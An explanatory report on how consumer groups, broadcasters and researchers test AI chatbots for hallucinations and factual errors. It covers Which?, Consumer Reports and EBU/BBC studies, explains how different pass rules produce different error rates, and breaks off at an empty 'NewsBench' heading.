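# Chatbot hallucinations and factual errors: what consumer and independent tests show

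## What counts as a chatbot error and how testers look for one

Chatbot hallucinations and factual errors are false statements in AI chatbots' answers to people's questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Perplexity are consumer products that reply in ordinary prose to whatever a user types. Many of their replies are right, but the wrong ones are written in the same fluent tone, and some contain invented facts, references or court cases. Since 2023, consumer groups, broadcasters, fact-checkers, researchers and courts have recorded such errors, with headline rates from a few per cent to 86%. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), chatbots may invent less than they used to, but they still give inaccurate answers in polished and very confident language.

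### How a chatbot produces an answer

Every chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model calculates the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. The chatbot picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer ends. Because the pick usually involves some chance, the same question can produce a different answer on a second try.

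No step in this loop checks whether a statement is true. The US standards agency NIST notes in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) that predicting the next word can produce accurate text, but also text that is inaccurate or contradicts itself. Because of how developers train and score models, a model with little information to go on often produces a plausible invention instead of "I don't know".

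A chatbot with web search sends a query to a search engine and gives the model text from some of the pages it finds, along with the question. A model whose training ended last year can then report this morning's news. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above some search results, also draw on web pages. But the answer is still a prediction, so it can contradict the page it cites, and the page itself can be out of date. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, gives examples of both problems. In May 2025 ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current head of the Catholic Church, although he had died and the page it cited named his successor, Leo XIV. Copilot said NATO had 30 members, not including Sweden. It had correctly relayed a 2023 news story, but Sweden had since joined.

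### Six wrong answers about a refund

Headlines tend to put all such failures under one word. An invented case helps to keep them apart.

A hypothetical shop called Brightwell gives online customers 30 days from delivery to claim a refund. Until January, it gave them 60. Customers must also request a return number first, because the warehouse turns away parcels without one. A user asks a chatbot: "How many days after ordering my kettle can I claim a refund from Brightwell?" The question contains a small mistake, because the 30 days start at delivery. A good answer gives the 30 days, corrects the starting point and mentions the return number. The table has six flawed answers, all of which are assumed to mention the return number except the incomplete one.

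| The chatbot's answer | Type of failure | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days from delivery, under Brightwell's "Kitchen Promise" | Hallucination | The shop has no such promise, and nobody ever wrote that it gives 45 days |
| 60 days from delivery | Outdated fact | This was the rule until January |
| 30 days from delivery | Incomplete answer | The deadline is right, but the parcel comes back for want of a return number |
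| 30 days from delivery, with a link to Brightwell's page on delivery charges | Sourcing error | The answer is right, but the linked page does not mention refunds |
| 90 days from delivery, with a link to a shopping blog | False claim repeated from a source | The blogger got it wrong, and the chatbot relayed the mistake faithfully |
| 30 days from the date of the order | False premise accepted | The chatbot confirmed the user's mistake, and if the kettle took two weeks to arrive, the user loses two weeks |

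A factual error is any false statement in an answer, whatever its source. The answers with 45, 60 and 90 days each contain one, and so does the answer that counts from the order date. The incomplete answer contains none, but anyone who follows it ends up without a refund. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a test of answers to US voters' questions for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), has a separate grade for such answers. It applies when the core of the answer is correct but a voter who relies on it could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

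Only the Kitchen Promise is a hallucination in the strict sense. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination test from researchers at Meta and a Hong Kong university, classifies false answers by what the model had access to. In one example, a model with training data up to September 2023 is asked at the end of 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris had hosted the Games since, but it agrees with the training data and so does not count as a hallucination. A description of the unique collections of a Hong Kong bookshop that never existed does count as one. The distinction matters to developers because the remedies differ. A model that abstains, by declining to answer or saying it does not know, invents less but gains no knowledge. Fresh web pages supply the missing knowledge, though Bang and colleagues add that someone may still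 have to check the result.

An outside tester can rarely draw this line with confidence, because 45 days and 60 days are both just wrong numbers to her. She has to find out that 60 was once correct, and she can call 45 an invention only after searching for a source and finding none. The EBU therefore defines fabricated facts as those that "appear to be" made up by the chatbot and that it did not take from a cited source. *HAD* (2025), a paper on automatic hallucination detection, separates statements that contradict established knowledge from fabrications that nobody can verify. The Brightwell answer contains both, since the shop's own rules contradict the 45 days and no source can be found for the Kitchen Promise. A model might also make up "30 days" without any support and happen to be right, and no grader would notice. So most consumer tests measure factual errors, even if their headlines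 call them something else.

### The word "hallucination"

Researchers have not agreed on what "hallucination" covers. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any inaccurate picture of the world inside the model that becomes visible to the user, whether the output contradicts a knowledge base or a document the model was summarising. On that definition the Tokyo answer does count, provided the tester's knowledge base is up to date. Liu and colleagues see it as an advantage that testers have to state which "world" they are grading against. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that only 35% of the recent hallucination papers it reviewed define the term as confident incorrectness.

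Others dislike the word "hallucination" itself. NIST prefers "confabulation" and notes the complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to a machine. A commentary from the United Nations University objects that a person who hallucinates senses something that isn't there, whereas a language model perceives nothing. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues for "bullshit" because the program is meant to produce convincing text without regard to truth, even when the text happens to be true. Pantsar and Fabry's *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (2024) rejects all three metaphors as unhelpful.

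The critics are right that "hallucination" suggests a passing lapse in a system that is normally accurate, when the same word-by-word prediction produces both true and false answers. But "confabulation" has the same problem, and most testers and newspapers use "hallucination". This report uses it only for a statement presented as fact that the model made up, with no support in its training data or in the sources it consulted, and uses "factual error" as the wider term.

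### How a test works

Testers start with questions, which can come from very different sources. The EBU took 30 from real searches by broadcasters' audiences for its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) and did not try to make them hard. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten US states, after consulting election officials, and added five per state that were worded to mislead. *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin's test for the British consumer group Which?, used 40 everyday questions, including one on each topic with a planted mistake or garbled wording. The Open Data Institute (ODI) generated more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs by machine from the British government's website. In a test described in Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard started from false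 stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread.

Testers next need reference answers, which are correct answers prepared in advance. Preparing them is slow if the chatbot's answers will be graded for completeness. De la Fuente and colleagues compiled theirs from the websites of state and local election authorities, and included the deadlines, exceptions and pending changes in the law that a voter would need. The correct answer can also depend on the date. The EBU told its graders to judge each answer by the facts on the day the chatbot gave it, so that later developments would not count against the chatbot.

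The tester then has to choose between the app or website that consumers use and the developer interface, or API, through which programs query a model. The EBU tested the free consumer versions with their default settings. An API makes it practical to ask thousands of questions, but the model behind it may lack the hidden instructions, filters and election safeguards that a company builds into its app. De la Fuente and colleagues queried five of their six models through APIs, with web search switched on, and typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand because Meta offered no comparable API. They warn that the Meta results cannot be directly compared with the rest, and that voters using the other companies' apps might see different answers.

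Earlier conversation can influence a chatbot's reply, so careful testers ask each question in a new chat or a clean browser. Random variation in the answers is harder to deal with. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once per model, state and language, and call the result a snapshot. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, which can reveal a chatbot that is right on some days and wrong on others. Repeating questions this often limits how many testers can ask, and the first report covers 22.

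Each test needs a rule for what counts as a correct answer or a failure. The EBU's journalists could find "some issues" or "significant issues" in an answer, and an accuracy issue was significant if the error could materially mislead a reader. De la Fuente and colleagues used four main grades: accurate and complete, incomplete, outdated, and verifiably inaccurate. They graded any contradiction of the reference answer as verifiably inaccurate, including an invented deadline, so their figures contain no separate count of hallucinations. The graders may be people, language models or both. In the ISD test, a language model first flagged possible problems in the answers to ordinary questions, and seven analysts then graded those answers by hand. A language model graded the answers to the misleading questions, and analysts who checked 5% of its work put its accuracy at 92% to 100%.

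The error rate depends on which answers a tester counts as failures. For the six Brightwell answers, a tester who fails only inventions reports an error rate of one in six, or 17%. One who fails any answer containing a false statement reports 67%, and one who also requires completeness and a sound source reports 100%. Abstentions also affect the rate, since a tester can count "I don't know" as a failure, count it separately or drop it from the total, as the EBU did with refusals. News reports of a test can leave the pass rule unclear. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that models "failed to correctly answer" in 57% of cases, a phrase that could include incomplete answers and abstentions as well as wrong ones.

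### Who does the testing, and what "independent" means

Consumer groups such as Which? test chatbots much as they test other products. Broadcasters, fact-checkers, universities, research institutes, specialist evaluation firms and the companies that build the models also test chatbots. "Independent" usually means only that the tester does not make the chatbot, but that still has some value. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who headed the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage (2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

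A tester who does not sell chatbots may still have a stake in the result. The EBU's members publish the news that chatbots summarise. The foreword to their study calls for more control over how AI companies use that news, and mentions a newspaper that has lost at least a quarter of the readers who came to it from search. The members had little to gain from a low error rate, though this does not make their findings wrong. They hid the chatbots' names from the graders, which guards against favouring one product but not against grading them all too harshly. NewsGuard sells data about false claims, and its intended customers include AI developers.

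Openness is a better protection, because it lets other people check the work. The EBU published the number of answers at each grade for every chatbot. Full Fact promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish its results in full, and its first report includes the questions and reference answers. NewsGuard has published combined rates without naming individual chatbots. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, it argues that the whole industry has the problem and that naming a "worst offender" would draw undue attention. But a combined rate doesn't show consumers which chatbot to avoid. A company's own test can also be quite open. Most of the researchers behind HalluLens worked at Meta, which makes a chatbot, and they released their code.

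Independence also does not make a set of questions representative. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their ten states partly because election rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, so they expected outdated answers. They say their results do not estimate how chatbots perform across the country.

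## Which? and Consumer Reports: everyday consumer questions

The British consumer group Which? has published two tests of chatbots, one on everyday questions in November 2025 and one on personal finance in mid-2026. Its American counterpart, Consumer Reports, has tested three chatbots on car-buying advice. In all three tests, chatbots gave answers that could cost a user money. None of the tests shows how often chatbots get such questions wrong, although a news agency has reported Which?'s scores as if they did.

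### The 2025 test

In September 2025 Laughlin and his colleagues put 40 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Meta AI and Perplexity. The questions covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. The researchers used a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose state can be saved and restored. According to Which?, they reset it to the same state between runs, used a clean browser every time and connected from a UK internet address, which provided at least one sign that the user was in Britain.

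Google doesn't show an AI Overview for every search. One appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions in this test, so the total is 228 answers instead of 240. Which? experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked every answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and "ethical responsibility". Ethical responsibility covers warnings, such as prominent advice to see a doctor in an answer about health. Which? then combined the marks into a score out of 100 for each tool.

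| Tool | Overall score, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 |
| Google AI Overviews | 70 |
| Gemini | 69 |
| Copilot | 68 |
| ChatGPT | 64 |
| Meta AI | 55 |

Perplexity got the highest marks for everything except ethical responsibility. But only three points separate the top four tools, which is too little to choose a product by. ChatGPT, the most widely used tool in Which?'s survey, came second to last.

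Which? adjusted the AI Overviews score in proportion to the missing questions and calls it comparable with the rest. The score still needs some caution, because the adjustment doesn't account for the difficulty of those questions. If Google tends to leave out the Overview when the web has no clear answer, the other tools were scored on 12 harder questions that AI Overviews did not answer. Laughlin compared Google's two products on the questions that both answered, and found differences in quality that were "at times striking". AI Overviews did better on law and health, and Gemini on money and travel.

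### What acting on the answers could cost

One question contained a deliberate mistake: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA is a British account for tax-free saving or investing, and the allowance is £20,000 a year. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and advised on investing the full £25,000. A saver who followed this advice could pay in £5,000 too much and break the rules of HMRC, the British tax authority. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure. Perplexity and Meta AI, the tool with the worst overall score, also suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

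When asked "Do I need travel insurance?", ChatGPT said it was mandatory for visits to the Schengen states, the European countries that have dropped border checks between them. In fact, the requirement applies to people who travel on a visa, and Which? points out that UK residents don't need a visa. That is slightly too broad, since a UK resident with an Indian passport, for example, does need one. At worst, ChatGPT's error leads a British tourist to buy a policy that the law doesn't require, and many tourists would want one anyway.

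The answers about delayed and cancelled flights could be more harmful. Copilot wrongly said passengers were always entitled to a full refund, and Meta AI got both the amount of compensation and the qualifying delay wrong. All the tools also suggested that an airline owes compensation only if the disruption was its fault. Laughlin explains that an airline which blames extraordinary circumstances has to prove them, and even then it may owe money if it could reasonably have got the passenger there on time. Because all the tools left this out, a passenger with a good claim might never file it, and asking a second chatbot would not have exposed the problem.

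Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, has a code that lets broadband customers leave a contract without penalty if their provider fails to deliver the promised speed. ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Meta AI all missed that the code is voluntary and that some providers haven't signed it. AI Overviews and Meta AI also said that customers could leave any contract penalty-free, but anyone who did so with a provider outside the code could face a bill for leaving early.

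Gemini's answer about a bad builder is harder to classify because it consists of poor advice and an omission. A grader who looked only for false statements might have passed it. Gemini advised the customer to withhold money. Which? recommends against this because the dispute can end in deadlock and the customer may be in breach of contract, which would weaken any later legal case. Gemini also directed the customer to the small claims court without suggesting that they get legal advice first.

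When asked about tax codes and refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to commercial tax-refund companies alongside HMRC's free service. Linking to these companies is not a factual error, but they are known for high fees, and Which? has seen reports that some submit fraudulent or deliberately incomplete claims. Ordinary search engines have the same weakness. Earlier in 2025, Which? criticised them for showing adverts for US visa services next to the official one, some charging over 400% more.

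The experts also found weak sourcing. An AI Overview about when to book flights relied on a three-year-old Reddit thread. For another travel question, Copilot listed Which? as a source but based its advice on other research. On legal questions, the tools often overlooked differences between the parts of the UK.

Which? chose these examples because they were bad. It does not say how many of the 228 answers contained a factual error, or how many would have cost the user anything.

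### The 2026 money test

For its second test, Which? used the free versions of the same tools, apart from Meta AI. Josh Wilson, its senior data journalist, picked 15 of the most-searched personal finance questions, on subjects including pensions, debt, mortgages and tax. He told Rowe on the Which? podcast *Can AI replace financial advice?* that he reinstalled the browser for each question. Specialists then marked the answers in their own fields.

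Wilson adapted the marking scheme from HELM, a Stanford University framework for evaluating language models. Each answer could earn up to 20 marks on each of five criteria, or 100 in all. The percentages in the table are shares of the marks available across all 15 questions.

| Tool | Overall | Accuracy | Honesty | Relevance and usefulness | Clarity and context | Ethical responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
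| Gemini | 68% | 67% | 69% | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| Copilot | 66% | 66% | 69% | 66% | 71% | 60% |
| Google AI Overviews | 63% | 61% | 69% | 64% | 63% | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 60% | 58% | 65% | 58% | 66% | 54% |
| Perplexity | 60% | 58% | 69% | 56% | 68% | 47% |

Perplexity came first in 2025 but tied for last place in the second test. That test used different questions and somewhat different criteria, so we can't tell from the two rankings whether any tool improved or declined.

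The tools did best on questions with a stable answer that many websites explain. The three highest-scoring topics were paying off debt, the value of the state pension and how equity release lets older homeowners get money out of their property. All five tools named the two main types of equity release and mentioned the risks, and Gemini's answer scored 90 out of 100. Most of the tools also handled missing information sensibly. When Wilson asked how much he could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for his salary and deposit, though Gemini and AI Overviews at first asked only for his salary.

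None of the five tools identified the savings accounts with the best rates. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that does not exist, which is a hallucination in the strict sense, and Copilot quoted inaccurate rates. A wrong rate for a real account is more likely to mislead a saver than an invented account, which is fairly harmless because nobody can put money into it. Wilson's explanation is that savings rates can change within a week or two, and a chatbot may take last month's figure from a web page with no sign that it is out of date.

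Other answers were also out of date. Copilot and AI Overviews both quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, when the main rates went up. A person who relied on the old rates would set aside too little for the tax bill. ChatGPT directed people who had lost track of a pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which has closed.

The most dangerous answers may have been those about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions. Wilson deliberately didn't say that he was in the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini told him that insurers look at the last 60 to 180 days of a customer's medical history, and ChatGPT cited American websites for this. British insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years. If a traveller declared only the last six months and then fell ill abroad, the insurer could refuse to pay. The question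 was arguably ambiguous, but people seldom state their country when they search, and a chatbot could ask, as most of these did about salaries.

Some of the links were no better than those in 2025. ChatGPT cited a Reddit thread on council tax reductions, and AI Overviews cited an Instagram video on ISAs. When Wilson asked how to sell a home quickly, Copilot showed a sponsored link to a firm that buys houses for cash, often below market value.

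### A score of 71 is not 71% correct

Both of Which?'s overall scores mix accuracy with other qualities. The overall scores in the money test match a plain average of the five criteria, so accuracy counts for a fifth. An answer with 4 marks out of 20 for accuracy and 18 for each of the other criteria would score 76 out of 100. The other criteria can also decide the ranking. About half of Gemini's lead over Perplexity comes from ethical responsibility.

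Even the accuracy column shows the average mark, not the share of answers that were right. A tool that got 12 marks out of 20 for accuracy on all 15 questions would score 60%, and so would one that got full marks on nine questions and none on the other six. A user would need to treat the two quite differently, because every answer from the first is somewhat flawed, while those from the second are either perfect or useless.

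Some news reports have treated the test's scores as percentages of correct answers. The Star's *'Glaring errors'*, a story from the news agency dpa, said that Perplexity came top of the 2025 test with "72% correct answers". DIGIT, a technology news site, gives 72% as Perplexity's mark for accuracy, which may be where dpa's figure came from. The overall scores, one of which was 71%, can't be percentages of correct answers either, because 28 right answers out of 40 would give 70% and 29 would give 72.5%. MLex's *Meta AI, ChatGPT among AI chatbots giving risky advice* (2025) makes a milder version of the same mistake by calling the 71% a "reliability score".

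For the same reason, subtracting ChatGPT's 58% from 100 does not give an error rate comparable with those from other tests. Two companies published error rates in September 2026. The financial technology firm Saturn found that 57% of answers to money questions were wrong, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). The startup Product.ai found factual conflicts in 86% of shopping questions, according to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026).

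### How the companies replied

After the 2025 test, Microsoft said that Copilot's answers include links and that it encourages people to verify them. OpenAI recommended turning on ChatGPT's search tool and said GPT-5, the default model at the time, was its most accurate so far. Google said Gemini reminds users to double-check and recommends a qualified professional for legal, medical and financial matters. Meta did not comment, and Perplexity sent only an automated acknowledgement.

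Google's description doesn't fit what Which? saw. Laughlin was surprised at how rarely the tools suggested a professional on legal and financial questions, and Gemini's answer about the builder is an example. The links that Microsoft and OpenAI mention help only users who open them and can recognise a bad source. Copilot's travel answer included a good link, but its advice differed from what the linked page said.

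The replies to the money test in 2026 were more combative. Google complained that it had not been able to see the searches or the responses, and that the report appeared to rest on "just 15 queries, which is not a representative sample size". The sample size is largely a fair objection to the table, because with 15 questions a single answer can move a tool's overall score by almost seven points, more than the gap between Gemini and AI Overviews. Wilson chose questions that many people search for, so they are more typical than an arbitrary list, but 15 are still too few to rank five products.

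The objection is much weaker against the individual errors. A tax rate that expired in 2024 is wrong however many other questions the tester asked. Wilson told Rowe that if Which? can get such answers, anybody can, and that the scope for harm would be enormous even if only one user in 10 or 20 got them. That is a fair defence of publishing the examples, but his figure is an illustration, and the test can't show whether the real one is higher or lower. Publishing the full responses would let Which? answer Google's complaint about not seeing the searches.

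OpenAI said its own testing, with search enabled, produced different results. This is a weaker rebuttal than it sounds, because ChatGPT cited American websites and Reddit in Which?'s test, so it had apparently searched the web for at least some answers. Answers also vary, so Which? could have received a bad answer to a question that ChatGPT later answered well for OpenAI. Wilson calls the test a snapshot. To settle the matter, someone would have to ask each question many times and report how often the error recurred.

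Microsoft defended its AI services by saying they are not designed to replace professional advice. That defence is reasonable for questions about mortgages or investments, where the answer depends on the person, but weak for questions about current capital gains tax rates, which anybody can look up.

### Consumer Reports goes car shopping

Keith Barry, who writes about cars for Consumer Reports, ran a smaller, more informal test for *Can You Use AI to Help You Buy a Car?* He asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, "What's the most reliable 3-row SUV?" He then asked them to compare each recommended car with an alternative. He kept the wording plain to see what an average user would get.

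The chatbots almost always recommended the Toyota Grand Highlander Hybrid, which is very reliable, and explained why. But they also suggested the Kia Telluride, Lexus GX, Buick Enclave and Hyundai Palisade, none of which comes near the top of Consumer Reports' reliability ratings. All three chatbots produced impressive comparison charts but frequently mixed up the 2024, 2025 and 2026 versions of a car, which was a serious mistake for one recently redesigned model.

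ChatGPT recommended two cars that do not exist. One was a "2026 Cadillac XT6", apparently based on outdated knowledge, since Cadillac discontinued the XT6 for the American market in 2025. The other was a "Lexus TX350h", which seems to be an invented name that blends two real models, the TX 350 and the RX 350h. A buyer would discover either error at the dealership at the latest, and would lose little more than time.

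Gemini's worst error was much harder to spot. Its answer included the claim that the Lexus GX had "received perfect 100/100 reliability scores from Consumer Reports", with a link to an article on the website Autoblog. Consumer Reports actually gives the GX 46 out of 100 for predicted reliability, among the lowest scores of any Lexus. Barry opened the link and found an older story about used SUVs that drew on several sources, including Consumer Reports. Gemini had summarised it incorrectly and applied the result to new cars. The answer combined a factual error with a sourcing error, and a car buyer who trusts Consumer Reports could spend tens of thousands of dollars based on the false score.

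ChatGPT took some specifications from a website that claimed to be, among other things, a church, a pawn shop and a zombie response team. The chatbots also repeated dealers' marketing as fact, and presented problems reported on owners' forums as common, though Consumer Reports' surveys show they are fairly rare. The results improved when Barry told the chatbots to use only primary sources.

Barry gives no error rate, and a single question couldn't support one. The question was also loosely worded. Tracy Anderman, who heads fact-checking at Consumer Reports, blames much of the trouble on the word "most", since what is best for one buyer may not suit another. Barry also compared the chatbots with a competing product from Consumer Reports, AskCR, an AI adviser for members that draws only on the organization's own data. Because the reference answer to this reliability question came from Consumer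 Reports' ratings, AskCR was almost certain to look good. The 100 out of 100 is still wrong by any standard.

### Consumer groups in other countries

The Portuguese consumer association DECO tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2025. It asked them about only three legal rights: to withdraw from a purchase, to use the guarantee on faulty goods and services, and to refuse old bills for essential services once the legal time limit has passed. DECO checked the answers for completeness as well as accuracy.

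DECO found the answers broadly factual but not fully complete, and many contained mistakes or conflicted with current law. Answers left out the 30 days that Portuguese customers have to withdraw from a contract they signed at home with a visiting salesperson, so a customer may assume that it is too late to cancel. They also omitted the "right of rejection" under the guarantee and gave incomplete lists of the services that count as essential.

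Most of the chatbots named no source, or named one and misquoted it. Several times they referred to DECO as if it had written the information, as Gemini did with Consumer Reports. DECO published no scores or counts, so its results can't be compared numerically with Which?'s. But they show the same pattern under a different legal system, with chatbots giving sound general explanations and leaving out exceptions.

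Earlier tests found some of these weaknesses too. When the Australian consumer group CHOICE asked about financial hardship for *Can you rely on AI for money advice?* (2024), ChatGPT and Meta AI directed Australians to American services. Wilson's insurance question drew the same kind of error two years later. KSAT's *Should you ask AI health questions?* (2024) reports that Consumer Reports compared five chatbots' health and safety advice with that of its own experts, and found some of the chatbots' advice inaccurate and potentially dangerous.

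Several of these organisations have a commercial interest in the results of their tests, as broadcasters do when they test answers about the news. Their members pay for advice that chatbots give for free, sometimes with the organisation's own name attached. Euroconsumers, an alliance of consumer groups, says its member groups in Italy, Belgium, Portugal and Spain are filing complaints with their national authorities about misleading chatbot answers. It fears these answers will damage trust in its own information. In July 2026 it launched Ollie, an AI agent for members built only on its organisations' articles, product tests and research (Euroconsumers, 2026).

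## Answers about the news

News is harder for a chatbot than most consumer questions because the events usually happened after the model's training ended. The chatbot has to search the web, judge sources of uncertain quality, reconcile conflicting accounts and get the exact details right, according to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). The best-known test of this is the October 2025 study by the EBU and the BBC, whose headline figure of 45% is often mistaken for an error rate.

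### How the broadcasters tested

Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, including "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Before each question, they added an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible" to see how chatbots treat their reporting. In total, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions, and the EBU bases its headline figures on those answers. Some broadcasters also asked local questions, which brought the total to about 3,000 answers.

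The journalists judged each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it kept opinion apart from fact, and whether it added opinions that a reader would attribute to the broadcaster. They rated an issue "significant" if it materially affected the quality being judged, for example if an inaccuracy could mislead a reader. Lesser problems counted as "some issues". An answer with no link to a specific page automatically failed on sourcing. The 45% includes every answer with at least one significant issue.

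### What is inside the 45%

Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. Accuracy issues, including misquotations, were significant in 20%, and context issues in 14%. Many answers had more than one of these problems. Including minor issues, 81% of answers had at least one issue, and 36% had only minor ones.

The 20% is therefore the figure closest to an error rate. The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), applies "misrepresent" to all 45%, which is too broad because a correct answer without a link doesn't misrepresent anything. Among answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% got its facts or quotations significantly wrong, which is closer to what most readers would take "misrepresent" to mean.

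The table shows the share of each chatbot's answers with significant issues. The accuracy column leaves out misquotations and comes from the counts in the study's appendix.

| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
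| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |

Gemini gave a quarter of the answers but 57% of those with a significant sourcing issue. Excluding Gemini lowers the share of answers with such an issue from 31% to 18%, and the headline figure from 45% to about 34%.

Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it used phrases such as "according to Radio France" but linked to a different organisation or to nothing. No other chatbot did this in more than 4% of its answers. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini repeatedly credited its claims to CBC News, but none of its five links led there. The EBU suspects that the instruction to use a broadcaster's sources led Gemini to name the broadcaster without using its work. The other three chatbots received the same instruction and mostly avoided the error, so this is a real flaw in Gemini. But few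 people begin a question with such an instruction, so ordinary users may have seen the error less often.

Gemini also had the fewest significant factual errors, though only by a few points, so the 76% is a poor guide to which chatbot gets facts right. Among answers that contained quotations, 20% of Gemini's had significant problems with them, compared with 4% of Copilot's. When misquotations are included, each of the four chatbots had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of its answers.

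The other chatbots also had sourcing problems. ChatGPT and Copilot, like Gemini, sometimes produced plausible links to pages that did not exist, including pages on the broadcasters' own sites. Perplexity listed 19 links under an answer about the earthquake in Myanmar but referred to only three of them. In a test by the Belgian broadcaster VRT, its sources for an answer about the "Gulf of America" included irrelevant articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

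An earlier test looked only at citations. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. Together, the tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. These figures are weak evidence about the accuracy of ordinary news answers, because people rarely ask a chatbot to trace a quotation. The tools tested have also since been replaced.

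### What the errors looked like

The question "Why were NASA astronauts stuck in space?" referred to Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, who spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days after their spacecraft malfunctioned. It was among the questions with the fewest problems overall, but Gemini told the Finnish broadcaster that no astronauts had been stuck and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. It gave the Portuguese broadcaster much the same answer. A user who had only half heard the story might have believed Gemini.

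Perplexity appears to have invented quotations from the Unite union and the city council when it answered a BBC question about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors. It also changed the wording of a real quotation. Unite's general secretary had said that members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions" without "any compensation" and kept the quotation marks. The meaning is preserved, but anyone who repeated the quotation would be attributing words to her that she didn't say.

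Omissions could be just as misleading. ChatGPT told VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to its source, researchers recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. That is 86% of the events investigated, whereas ChatGPT's answer implied about 11%.

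Apart from sourcing, the chatbots had the most trouble with fast-moving stories and those that depended on detailed figures. Significant issues affected 47% of answers about the death toll in Myanmar, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU had to choose its questions well before the test, so they probably covered fewer breaking stories than users' actual questions do.

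### What improved after the BBC's first round

The BBC had run a smaller version of the test on its own, collecting answers in December 2024 and publishing the results in February 2025. According to Owen (2025), the graders were BBC journalists with expertise in each topic. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* reports that they found significant issues in 51% of answers and at least some issues in 91%. Of the quotations that chatbots attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article. Gemini wrongly said that the National Health Service (NHS) recommends quitting smoking by methods other than vaping, when the NHS does recommend vaping to smokers who want to quit.

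The share of BBC-graded answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers in the first round to 37% of 237 in the second. The EBU compared only the BBC's gradings because the later 45% figure covers 22 broadcasters and so isn't directly comparable with the 51%.

Most of the clear progress was in presentation. The share of answers that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%, and the share that lacked context fell from 22% to 13%. Accuracy improved less. The share of answers with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, and with samples this small the difference could be chance. Gemini's share fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. ChatGPT may not have improved because it ran on the same model, GPT-4o, in both rounds.

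Two changes in the method complicate the comparison between the two rounds. The BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which should have made improvement harder. But the second round probably had fewer breaking stories, which should have made it easier.

The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published another round. It was still citing the 45% figure when it lobbied at a United Nations meeting on AI governance in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). ChatGPT's free version had moved to GPT-5 before the study came out, so the figures describe products from mid-2025.

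### NewsBench

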